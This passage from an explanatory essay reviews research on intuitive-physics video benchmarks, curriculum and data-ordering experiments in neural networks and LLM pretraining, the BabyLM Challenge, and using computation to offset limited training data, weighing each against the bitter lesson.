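Several of the same researchers helped to make a more difficult test. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, used a game engine to produce 1,416 realistic videos, many with moving cameras, in which something always hides the object for a time. Each scene has two possible and two impossible versions. A ball that rolls straight on is behaving normally on a clear path, for example, but not if there is a brick in the way. The motion alone therefore doesn't reveal the answer. The scores for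 IntPhys 2 in this table are for videos whose answers the researchers kept secret:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| People | not given | 92.4% |

More video of the usual kind doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) found that a V-JEPA 2 model trained on over 1.73 million hours of video scored 52 per cent on IntPhys 2. A smaller V-JEPA trained on 128 hours scored 54 per cent, and one trained on child's-eye video scored 50 per cent.

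The models' internal representations may contain information about what is physically possible that their prediction errors don't reflect. To test this, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to sort possible from impossible videos using those representations. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes scored between roughly 55 and 68 per cent on IntPhys 2 for every video model tested, including models built to generate video. These results are better than the surprise scores but still far below human performance.

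Other studies cast doubt on what the 98 per cent meant. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, flipped and reversed the benchmark videos. A mirrored video is still physically possible, but in an upside-down or backward one, things fall upwards or otherwise move impossibly. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for the upside-down and backward videos and not for the mirrored ones, as it should. On IntPhys, the pattern was the opposite. The model may therefore have passed IntPhys by detecting unusual patterns of motion.

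Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a similar problem in V-JEPA 2. In their animations, a ball fell towards either a solid platform or a hole, then either stopped at that level or kept going. The model's error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it, so the model was right about the hole and wrong about the platform. A fixed error threshold for detecting impossible events wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible videos. DARPA's evaluators had seen the same tendency in much earlier systems.

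The newest general models have not closed the gap with people. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, November 2026) introduced IntPhys-X, a test that requires a model to combine what it sees with what it hears. On the part of the test that gives no examples first, the paper's own model averaged 65.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.3 per cent. People scored between 84 and 99 per cent, depending on the task.

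These results weaken the claim that watching video is enough, but they don't show that built-in objects would help. The closest to a direct comparison is Xu and Cai's test of V-JEPA models on PLATO's videos. On unbroken paths, a large V-JEPA scored about 68 per cent, against PLATO's 89. On inertia, all four V-JEPA models scored below 50 per cent, against PLATO's 73. But PLATO had trained on videos from the same simulator, while the V-JEPA models had trained on real ones, so PLATO's advantage may come partly from familiarity. A fairer test would be to run an object-based model on IntPhys 2, but someone would first have to outline the objects. The benchmark doesn't come with suitable outlines, and Xu and Cai had to make their own with a separate annotation tool.

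## Teaching in stages: does the order of training data matter?

Staged training should be easier to test than built-in knowledge of objects, because a researcher can give two copies of a model the same examples and change only the order. Researchers have run such tests on language since the early 1990s, when the networks had only a few thousand parameters. The best-known early result favoured staged training.

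### Starting small

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suspected that children learn language well partly because they are immature. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), he tested the idea on a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. After each word, the network feeds a copy of its internal state back in as extra input, and this copy is its only memory of the sentence so far.

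The sentences came from a small artificial language with singular and plural nouns, verbs that required, allowed or ruled out an object, and relative clauses. In "boys who chase dogs see girls", the network has to retain "boys" to predict "see" rather than "sees". When Elman trained the network on the full language, it failed even on its training sentences. He then tried starting with either simpler sentences or a more limited memory.

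| Phase | Staged sentences: share with relative clauses | Staged memory: words before each reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 5 or 6 |
| 4 | 75% | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | 100% | no resets |

When Elman staged the sentences, the network went through each phase's 10,000 sentences five times. In the staged-memory version, the network trained on the full language throughout, but Elman wiped its memory every few words. Its first phase took twelve passes instead of five, and then it learned quickly. Both networks ended up predicting well, even on new sentences. Elman considered the memory version closer to real childhood, because children hear complicated sentences from the start while their memory is still growing.

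He attributed the result to how networks search for a solution. Training changes the parameters in small steps, so a network that starts towards a poor solution may never get away from it. The full language has many poor solutions because number, verb type and relative clauses interact. A network that sees only short sentences, or only fragments of long ones, first learns to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural. These distinctions then narrow the search when harder sentences are introduced.

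Starting small can also do harm. Elman's example was exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If training doesn't include the case with two 1s until late, the network typically learns the rule "at least one input is 1" and can't unlearn it. Starting small therefore helps only if the early examples lead the network towards the right rule.

### The failed replication

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, repeated the staged-sentence experiment with the same network design and a nearly identical grammar. They also added rules about meaning. For example, only people could walk something, and it had to be a dog. They made five languages that differed in how often these rules held between a noun and the relative clause describing it, and a sixth with no rules about meaning, like Elman's.

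For each language, 20 networks started with simple sentences and moved in stages to a mixture that was 75 per cent complex sentences. Another 20 trained on that mixture from the beginning. Each of the 240 networks made 26 passes through 10,000 sentences.

The staged networks did not outperform the networks that started with the full mixture in any of the six languages. Among the languages with rules about meaning, starting with the full mixture helped more when the relative clauses followed the rules more often, which made the language more like English. Rohde and Plaut argued that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first without any help. When the words inside a clause also give clues about the noun outside it, a network can use short-range patterns to learn long-range ones. A network that has seen only simple sentences learns patterns that it later has to unlearn.

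Rohde and Plaut then looked for conditions in which starting small would help, and found one. Every sentence in the final mixture had to be complex, and the relative clauses had to be unrelated to the rest of the sentence, even in grammatical number. The staged networks then had an error of 0.064, compared with 0.105 for the others. Rohde and Plaut considered such conditions unlike natural language.

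Rohde and Plaut also repeated the comparison with training settings close to Elman's, including a much higher learning rate (the size of each training step) and initial parameters very close to zero. The staged networks again did worse, with an error of 0.107 against 0.088, but both errors were more than 20 times the 0.0042 that networks reached with their own settings. Elman's network may therefore have failed on the full language because of poor settings rather than because it started with a mature memory. But poor settings don't explain why staging helped his network succeed, and Elman had reported getting the same pattern with several different settings.

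The fuller journal version, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), reached the same conclusion about limited memory. Neither simpler input nor limited memory was necessary, and both hindered learning as the language became more like English. This resembles Sutton's account of other fields, since an aid borrowed from childhood became unnecessary once researchers trained the network better. Here, though, the improvement came from better training settings, not more computation.

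### Curriculum learning

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in 2009 under the name curriculum learning. They showed that training on easy examples before hard ones can make a network learn faster and do better on new examples. Many researchers then tried different timetables and measures of difficulty.

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tested thousands of orderings of training data. Some went from easy to hard, some from hard to easy, and some were random, but all three kinds started with a small set of examples and gradually enlarged it. On standard benchmark data, random order did as well as the planned orders or better, so any benefit came from the growing training set. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or the data were noisy, but hard-to-easy order did not. Wu and colleagues also found that networks trained without a curriculum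 learn examples in a highly consistent order, much as Rohde and Plaut's networks learned short-range patterns first.

Order can have large effects in special cases. In *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), networks learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With the usual reshuffling before every pass, a network got 0.30 per cent of test problems right after 5,000 passes. With the same examples in a fixed order, networks reached 99.5 per cent within 659 passes. One of the successful orders was chosen at random and then kept, so the examples didn't have to go from easy to hard. The effect also took hundreds of passes to build up, whereas language models usually see most of their text only a few times.

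Planned order may matter more for a robot learning by trial and error than for a network that predicts words. A robot that falls at the first step of every staircase learns little about how to climb, so there is good reason to start it on easier ground, as Rudin and colleagues did. The network gets an informative error from every word, however hard the sentence is.

### Children's speech in age order

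Researchers invented the curricula in these experiments. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested the order in which children actually hear language. They used CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children that records each child's age and contains about 29 million words in English. They also had GPT-4 write a similar quantity of conversations involving children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15.

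They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on each collection in three orders. Each time, they divided the text into four or five sections and made ten passes through one section before moving to the next. They then tested the models' grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Order | Real conversations | Generated conversations |
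|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| Oldest first | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Random | 76.9% | 79.5% |

The differences were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Scores for judging which words have similar meanings hardly changed either. Training in age order worked no better than training in reverse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that children learn from so few words because of the order in which they hear language.

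The test was limited because about 90 per cent of the real conversations involve children between two and five, so the youngest-first order covered little of childhood outside those ages. Splitting the data into sections may also have hurt the model's learning. When Feng and colleagues trained it in the ordinary way, with repeated passes through all the real conversations together, it scored 78.3 per cent, slightly above all three orders. A second model, RoBERTa, barely learned from the sectioned data.

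Content made more difference than age order. A mixture of the same size from the BabyLM contest, including storybooks, conversation and Wikipedia, raised GPT-2's grammar score to 82.9 per cent. Shuffling the remarks within a conversation lowered the score on real conversations by about one point. Entrants in the BabyLM contest had tried other curricula, such as sorting text by how common its words are.

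### Easy text first in larger models

Wu and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect curricula to help large language models, because developers usually stop training well before the models have learned all they could from their text. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters each, on up to 100 billion tokens. They ranked documents by six measures of difficulty, such as variety of vocabulary and how far a compression program could shrink the text.

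In the simplest experiment, models with half a billion parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from easy to hard. With five of the six measures of difficulty, the sorted models were ahead until about 4 billion tokens. The lead then shrank, and by the end most were level with the shuffled model or slightly better. Leaving text that another model predicted poorly until last worked badly, probably because much of it was garbled.

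Some of the other timetables did better. With the compression measure, running through the whole range from easy to hard ten times produced a best score 2.2 per cent above the shuffled model's, and matched that model's best with 41.7 per cent fewer steps. Training on sorted text and then on shuffled text gave lasting gains of up to 3.5 per cent. These savings are useful, but they mean that training on sorted text is equivalent to training on less than twice as much shuffled text. Zhang and colleagues trained just one model for each combination in the main comparisons, so the best result among the many combinations may be partly due to luck.

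Later results are mixed. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on randomly ordered data with models trained on one of three linguistic curricula, including one based on the age at which people learn words. All went through the same broad phases of learning. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the difference narrowed with model size. Sorting by difficulty also changed when each source of text appeared in training, and the experiments could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of source order.

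*ZGCM-1* (2026) compares two training runs of a model with 7 billion parameters over 10 billion tokens. In one run, the ordinary prose went from simple to complex vocabulary. That run had an error on code of 0.81 bits per byte, compared with 1.99 for the other, but did slightly worse on general knowledge. The developers didn't sort the code by difficulty, and they removed documents with extreme vocabulary scores only for the sorted run, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on code came from teaching easy material first.

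*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) examined the choice of early training material separately from its order. It describes a warm-up on specially selected data before ordinary training. At 75 billion tokens, the model had a perplexity of 12.60 with the warm-up and 12.66 without it. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. When only the order of the warm-up data changed, perplexities at an earlier stage ranged from 7.67 to 7.70. Both differences are less than half a per cent.

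### Saving the best data for last

Developers of large models commonly train in stages, but they sort text mainly by quality. They start with a broad collection, then increase the share of the best text, or of text on valuable subjects such as mathematics and code, towards the end. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, then trained again on the best 1 trillion of them. Its average score on more than 50 tests levelled off during the first stage and rose again when the second began.

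Late material has the advantage that little comes after it to overwrite what the model has learned. But this can conflict with another common practice. In its basic form, each training step changes the parameters $w$ by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the direction in which the error on the current text rises fastest and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Developers usually lower $\eta_t$ as training goes on, so that the parameters settle down. Suppose it falls in a straight line from its maximum to zero, and $s$ is the fraction of training completed. The last tenth of the text then gets this share of the total step size:

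$$\frac{\int_{0.9}^{1}(1-s)\,ds}{\int_{0}^{1}(1-s)\,ds} = \frac{0.005}{0.5} = 1\%$$

If the learning rate instead stays at its maximum until the last 4 per cent of training and then falls to zero, the last tenth of training gets about 8 per cent of the summed learning rate. These shares are only a rough guide to how much the model learns, but they show that a developer could save the best text for last and then make little use of it because the learning rate is already low.

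*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo et al., 2025) concluded that this conflict had held back earlier curricula. It proposed lowering the learning rate less and averaging several late copies of the model to smooth out the noise from large steps. With text sorted from worst to best, this raised average test scores by 1.64 per cent over shuffling, in models with 1.5 billion parameters. The *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) and *Puro-2B* (2026) adopted the method for small models, averaging six late copies.

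The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) shows the same conflict in a test of four combinations of training data and learning rate schedule. Using more high-quality text in the last tenth of training improved scores when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but made them slightly worse when the rate had been falling gradually throughout.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gives the most thorough evidence, from more than 250 runs. The researchers took models trained on general web text and trained them further, keeping both the amount of further training and the amount of mathematical text in it fixed. Mixing the mathematics with web text from an earlier point gave a lower error on mathematics than saving it all for the end when the learning rate fell throughout this period, but a higher error when the rate was constant. In all 19 sets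 of runs that varied the timing, it was best to keep the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lower it only in the last 10 to 40 per cent of the remaining training.

High-quality text doesn't always help most at the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put the same text into different tenths of training. Under some learning-rate schedules, the best tenth came well before the end, and the researchers could predict its position from the training settings.

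Order matters in present-day pretraining, but for reasons that have little to do with a child's readiness to learn. The early text doesn't have to be simple, and the best place for high-quality text depends on a training setting with no obvious counterpart in a classroom. Developers also choose the order by measuring results, which Sutton would have little reason to oppose.

### LittleLearner: a primary-school syllabus

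A school syllabus sets both what pupils learn and when. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on almost nothing beyond the American elementary curriculum (kindergarten to Grade 5, which ends at about age ten or eleven). They wanted to know whether later training gives a model new abilities or only brings out what it already learned in pretraining. This is hard to tell with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what was in their pretraining text.

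They filtered a large collection of educational web pages in several steps:

1. They discarded pages on which more than 5 per cent of the words are ones people typically learn after the age of 12.
2. A language model judged the school level of a sample of pages, and they trained cheaper classifiers to imitate its judgements on the rest.
3. They removed pages with algebra or other advanced notation.
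4. They removed pages containing terms that mostly appear in material for older pupils.

On two sets of texts with known school levels, the filter kept only 35 to 42 per cent of the elementary material and almost none of the more advanced material. Li and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on the 88 billion tokens that passed the filter, and a matching model of each size on unfiltered pages. The largest model trained on filtered text could explain gravity in a sentence, but answered that "Schrödinger's cat is a cat with two faces."

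On school mathematics, larger models did much better at what the syllabus covered. They also did somewhat better on Grade 6 and 7 problems, which overlap with earlier arithmetic, but hardly any better on Grade 8. The smallest restricted model did better at elementary mathematics than its unfiltered counterpart, perhaps because advanced material did not take up any of its few parameters. This advantage disappeared in the larger models, as one would expect from the bitter lesson.

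Post-training had a similar limit. Li and colleagues gave the 5-billion-parameter model worked examples to learn from, then used reinforcement learning. The model improved on elementary problems but only modestly on harder ones, even when the reinforcement learning included questions from higher grades. The unfiltered model, trained on the same questions, improved much more on the harder problems. Putting three worked solutions in the prompt helped slightly with elementary problems and not at all with advanced ones.

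These results concern the content of pretraining, because Li and colleagues compared restricted text with unrestricted text rather than two orders of the same text. They also warn against treating LittleLearner as a model of a child. It was trained on hundreds of times more language than a child hears, and it was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit ones, although pupils learn single-digit division first.

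The results also don't show that an elementary start would hold a model back if ordinary pretraining followed. The post-training was far shorter than pretraining, so its failure to add Grade 8 mathematics is weak evidence about what several billion tokens of secondary-school text would do. To test the effect of order, researchers could train one model on the elementary collection and then on more advanced pages, and another on the same pages shuffled together. Li and colleagues propose something close to the first half of this test. They would introduce negative numbers or algebra after the elementary phase and measure how quickly the model learns them and how much it forgets.

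## BabyLM: language models trained on a child's number of words

Li and colleagues restricted the content of LittleLearner's training text but not the amount. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, restricts the amount instead. Entrants can train a language model almost any way they like, but on no more than 100 million words. The argument against designing a childhood for AI is weakest when data are limited, so childlike methods should have a good chance in this contest.

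*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) bases the limit on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech that isn't addressed to them. That comes to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, and fewer than 100 million by 13. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a wider range, in which a five-year-old may have heard 6 to 60 million words and a 20-year-old who reads a great deal may have reached 400 million.

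Large language models train on trillions of words. A collection of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a child would have to hear 200 million words a day until the age of 13 to match even a trillion-word training set.

This ratio overstates how inefficient the models are, because a large model also learns law, programming and dozens of languages. Frank adds that researchers often test models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. Still, he thinks a gap would remain under fairer tests. Even a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, and in 2023 Frank saw no similar ability in models trained on a human amount of text.

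### Why children might need less

Frank considers three explanations, which could all be true. Evolution may have given children core knowledge, or brain wiring that quickly leads to it. Children also see, hear and touch the things people talk about, whereas a language model learns about the world mostly from text. And adults talk with children, often in simplified sentences. Frank suspects that interaction matters for machines too, since chatbots became much better at conversation after training on human feedback.

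These explanations correspond to three ingredients of developmental design: built-in structure, a body with senses, and caregivers. BabyLM entrants have tried a version of each. Someone who agrees with Sutton would also suggest that a general method could learn much more from the same words with more computation. The contest has produced evidence about this too, though at first the organisers didn't intend it to.

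### The rules, the text and the tests

The contest has two main tracks. Models in the Strict track can train on up to 100 million words, and those in the Strict-Small track on up to 10 million, about as many as a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first two contests, entrants could train their models on the same text as many times as they liked.

The organisers supply a collection of text, but since 2024 entrants have been free to use their own instead. In 2023, about 56 per cent of the supplied text was speech, including film subtitles, and the rest came from sources such as children's books and Wikipedia. Conversations with children made up 5 per cent. The organisers raised this to 29 per cent the following year, after learning of more transcripts in CHILDES, the collection that Feng and colleagues used to test the effect of age order.

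The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives the example of "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets the pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. Individual people choose the expected sentence about 89 per cent of the time. Other tests cover understanding, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and basic knowledge of the world.

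### 2023: hundreds of passes through the text

The first contest drew 31 papers and 162 models. Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel won both main tracks with ELC-BERT, a transformer in which each layer receives a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs. It scored 0.74 overall in the Strict track, compared with 0.71 for Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens of text.

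ELC-BERT owed its lead over Llama 2 to a test of how models generalise. The two were almost level on BLiMP, at 85 and 84 per cent, and Llama 2 did better on the tests of language understanding, even though only ELC-BERT had extra training for them. To test generalisation, researchers train a model to sort sentences using examples that fit two rules. For instance, every sentence in one group contains both an adjective and the word "the", and no sentence in the other group contains either. They then use sentences such as "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the", to find out which rule the model has learned. ELC-BERT was more likely than Llama 2 to learn the grammatical rule, here the one about adjectives. This is useful, but it doesn't make ELC-BERT the better language model for most purposes.

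ELC-BERT also went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, and the version for the smaller track went through its text more than 2,000 times. Warstadt and colleagues point out that ELC-BERT processed about as many training examples as BERT, an earlier model, from a text collection only about 3 per cent as large. They considered this much repetition implausible as a model of childhood and too expensive for many universities.

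Changes to the architecture, the training objective and the preparation of the text helped most. The winner of a third track, which also allowed data other than text, cut documents into chunks and joined them in new combinations. Doing this 40 times produced as many training examples as 4 billion words of text would, and worked better than making 40 passes through the same examples. Other teams did well by training on short passages or single sentences.

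Thirteen teams tried curriculum learning, the most popular approach, sorting text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity and other measures. Warstadt and colleagues judged these attempts "largely unsuccessful", which matches the results of most other tests of training order. One team systematically compared many kinds of curriculum and found that none produced widespread improvement.

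### 2024: more computation, higher scores

Charpentier and Samuel won both tracks again in 2024, with GPT-BERT. GPT models learn to predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT models learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT learns both, and filling in missing words made up about seven-eighths of its training. It scored 86.1 per cent on BLiMP with 100 million words and 81.2 per cent with 10 million. Its training text combined the BabyLM collection with equal amounts of educational web pages and machine-written text, so only about 10 per cent was speech from conversations with children, according to Bazin and colleagues.

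In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that used more computation did better. They fitted a statistical model to the entries' scores, controlling for track and type of architecture. Each additional unit on a logarithmic scale of computation was associated with 2.7 more points, a relationship very unlikely to be due to chance. Teams with more computing power may also have been more experienced, so the figure doesn't show how much any one team would have gained by training for longer. But Sutton would have expected models that used more computation to do better, even with the number of words fixed.

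A second analysis compared the entrants' methods:

| Method | Estimated effect on average score |
|---|---|
| Creating a new dataset | +4.8 |
| Changing the training objective | +4.5 |
| Changing the architecture | +3.5 |
| Curriculum learning | −3.6 |
| Building in linguistic biases | −7.3 |

The estimate for curriculum learning narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the one for linguistic biases easily met it. This is the closest the contest has come to testing built-in structure, and the result fits the bitter lesson. However, the teams chose their own methods and few used linguistic biases, so the estimate could reflect some weak entries rather than a flaw in the idea.

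The Transmitter describes an exception among the curricula, one that improved results in several languages. Suchir Salhan and colleagues changed which words the model had to fill in, rather than the order of the sentences. The model started with nouns and verbs, then moved on to other parts of speech, in an order based on theories of how children acquire language.

The 2024 contest also had a track for models that learn from images and text. Three teams entered, and none of their models beat the organisers' baseline models. The best entry averaged 61.3 on the language tests and 52.6 on the tests with images, compared with 65.2 and 54.5 for the best baseline. This is poor evidence against learning through the senses, because the images were still pictures and half of the words in the organisers' dataset were captions, which few children learn to talk from. But Hu, Mueller and colleagues note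 that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words.

### 2025 and 2026: a limit of ten passes

After the 2024 results, the organisers limited the total number of words a model could process in training, counting repeats. The limit was a billion words in most tracks and 100 million in the smallest, or about ten passes through the training text. They wanted training to be closer to a child's experience and teams with modest budgets to have a fair chance.

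They also added a track for learning from a teacher. In the winning entry, a small model continued a story, a Llama model graded the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning used the grades as rewards. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these average scores on language tasks:

| Track | Best entry | Best baseline |
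|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Images and text | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Learning from a teacher | 54.4 | 54.1 |

The baselines in the two text-only tracks included versions of GPT-BERT retrained under the new limit, and no entry in the larger track matched them. The best entry in the smaller track trained its model more on the words it predicted least accurately. The teacher's grades helped only slightly, if at all. Separate tests measured how closely the models resembled people, for instance in the order they learned words. On these tests, the best entry in the smaller track scored 31.5, compared with 19.8 for the best baseline.

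The link between computation and score mostly disappeared, and Charpentier and colleagues found it only in the track with a teacher. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, since the new rule had removed the simplest way to use more computation, which was to go through the text again.

For 2026, the organisers added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that they also ended the separate tracks for images and teachers, because these had attracted few entries and had not produced better models. Entrants can still use both methods in the main tracks. The organisers also removed hateful and sexualised material from a collection meant to suit children. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes another contest, devoted to Chinese.

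The rules still don't limit computation itself. Choshen and colleagues explain that, by some estimates, a child's brain does more computation than the contest's models use in training. If so, a model that learns from few words using a lot of computation may be more like a child, in that respect, than one that trains quickly on a large collection of text.

### What the models show about infants

Linguists have long disagreed about whether children could learn grammar just from what they hear. Noam Chomsky argued that they couldn't, because the sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars. He concluded that children must be born with constraints specific to language, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. If a network without such constraints learned grammar as well as a child does, from the same amount of speech, that would be strong evidence against Chomsky's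 argument.

Bazin and colleagues reviewed the BabyLM winners and related studies in September 2026 and concluded that no network has done this yet. The best BLiMP scores are close to the human level, but BLiMP mostly covers common constructions. The debate is about rarer ones, such as questions formed from complex statements. To turn "The boy who is tired can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", which belongs to the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Networks trained on 9.6 million words of CHILDES failed to follow this rule. Other small models did hardly better than chance on questions, and increasing their training text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

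The review doesn't conclude that Chomsky was right either. Another network might succeed where these failed, so their failure doesn't prove that innate grammar is necessary. The comparison with children is also inexact. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times gets far more exposure to each sentence than a child does, but it can't see what the people in the transcripts are looking at.

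Childlike text has had mixed effects. Small GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES or of Wikipedia, though in another study they did better with a more childlike collection. Bazin and colleagues take the lack of a consistent benefit as a sign that the models and infants learn differently. This seems premature, because it assumes that children learn grammar better from conversation than they would from an encyclopedia, which no one has tested. Children in some societies learn to talk even though they hear very little speech addressed to them.

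For someone building a language model, the mixed results matter more than the theory. If childlike text gave a large advantage per word, the advantage should have shown up by now on a test as simple as BLiMP.

### Can computation replace data?

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a language model could do with a fixed amount of text and as much computation as it could use. They asked this because the computation spent on pretraining was growing about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text was growing by only about 3 per cent. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, somewhat more than BabyLM's larger limit.

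The obstacle is overfitting. A network that is too large for its training text, or trained on it too many times, starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. In earlier work cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), repeating text up to about four times was nearly as good as having new text, but further repetition soon brought much less benefit. Kim and colleagues had the same problem with model size, as their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million under ordinary settings.

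Their first remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, larger models were always better, and the loss followed the formula

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The first term shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so the formula predicts that a single model could get as low as 3.43. The best loss under ordinary settings was 3.75.

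They then trained several models separately, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. The models probably learn different features of the text, so together they miss less. An average of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the formula predicts for a single model of any size.

Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as savings in data by calculating how much text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. If it would need $D'$ tokens to match a new method trained on $D$ tokens, the saving is a factor of $D'/D$.

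| Method | Lowest predicted loss | Saving at that loss | Saving with models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Weight decay and averaging | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The safer figure is 3.75, which comes from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, because 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The savings were similar in experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest they would continue at larger scales. The finished system can also be small. When Kim and colleagues trained one small model on the original text and text generated by a group of eight models, it kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage.

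Kim and colleagues also report a much larger saving in data, 17.5 times, for an existing model that they trained further on mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens did slightly better, on average, than one trained on 73 billion. But the single model used another team's settings, while the eight copies used settings that Kim and colleagues had improved. Smaller batches alone accounted for a good part of the gain, so extra computation explains only part of the 17.5-fold saving.

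Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, tried a different way to use computation, on BabyLM's own data limits. They note that a competitive model for 10 million words can train in minutes on one graphics processor, and cite "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to ask what more computation could do. An ordinary transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A recursive transformer uses the same block of layers repeatedly:

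$$h_r = F(h_{r-1}), \qquad r = 1, \dots, R$$

Here $h_0$ represents the input, $F$ is the shared block, and $R$ is the number of repetitions. Raising $R$ adds computation but almost no parameters, so it gives the network little extra capacity to memorise.

The gains were small. With 10 million words, the recursive model averaged 45.8 per cent on three tests, and the best ordinary model averaged 45.1. With 100 million words, the scores were 63.9 and 63.5, though the recursive model had only a third as many parameters. Ordinary models gained about 18 points from the tenfold increase in text, so by a rough conversion the recursive design helped less than 10 to 15 per cent more text would have. More repetition didn't always help the recursive model, and in one series of tests scores peaked at 16 repetitions. But ordinary models got worse when Gülbahar and colleagues gave them the same extra computation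 as more passes through the text.

Computation can therefore replace some data, if the method prevents overfitting. None of these techniques imitates childhood. Weight decay and averaging are general methods of the kind Sutton recommends, and they have reduced the data needed more clearly than anything in BabyLM that was modelled on a child.

### What remains of the gap

A fourfold or fivefold saving is small next to a ratio of 100,000, but most of that extra data isn't needed to learn basic grammar. GPT-BERT came within three points of individual people on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, and models acquire much of their grammatical knowledge from the first 10 million. Children are still ahead, since by some estimates they process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words, and they don't need hundreds of passes over the same words.

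The gap is much wider in other areas. GPT-BERT scored only 58.4 per cent on the 2024 test of world knowledge, where guessing would score 50, and most entries did worse. In a study to which Charpentier and colleagues gave an award, models trained on 100 million words also fell well short of children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. Small models still can't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt, which is the closest they come to learning a board game from its rules. The organisers tried to use prompts for some of the 2025 tests but had to return to retraining the models for each task. Earlier research suggests that the ability develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 20 times BabyLM's larger limit.

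A child's other senses would be most likely to help with knowledge of the world, and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for those senses. Recordings from cameras worn on children's heads allow a better test because they capture what a child sees while people are talking.

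## Models trained on video from children's head cameras

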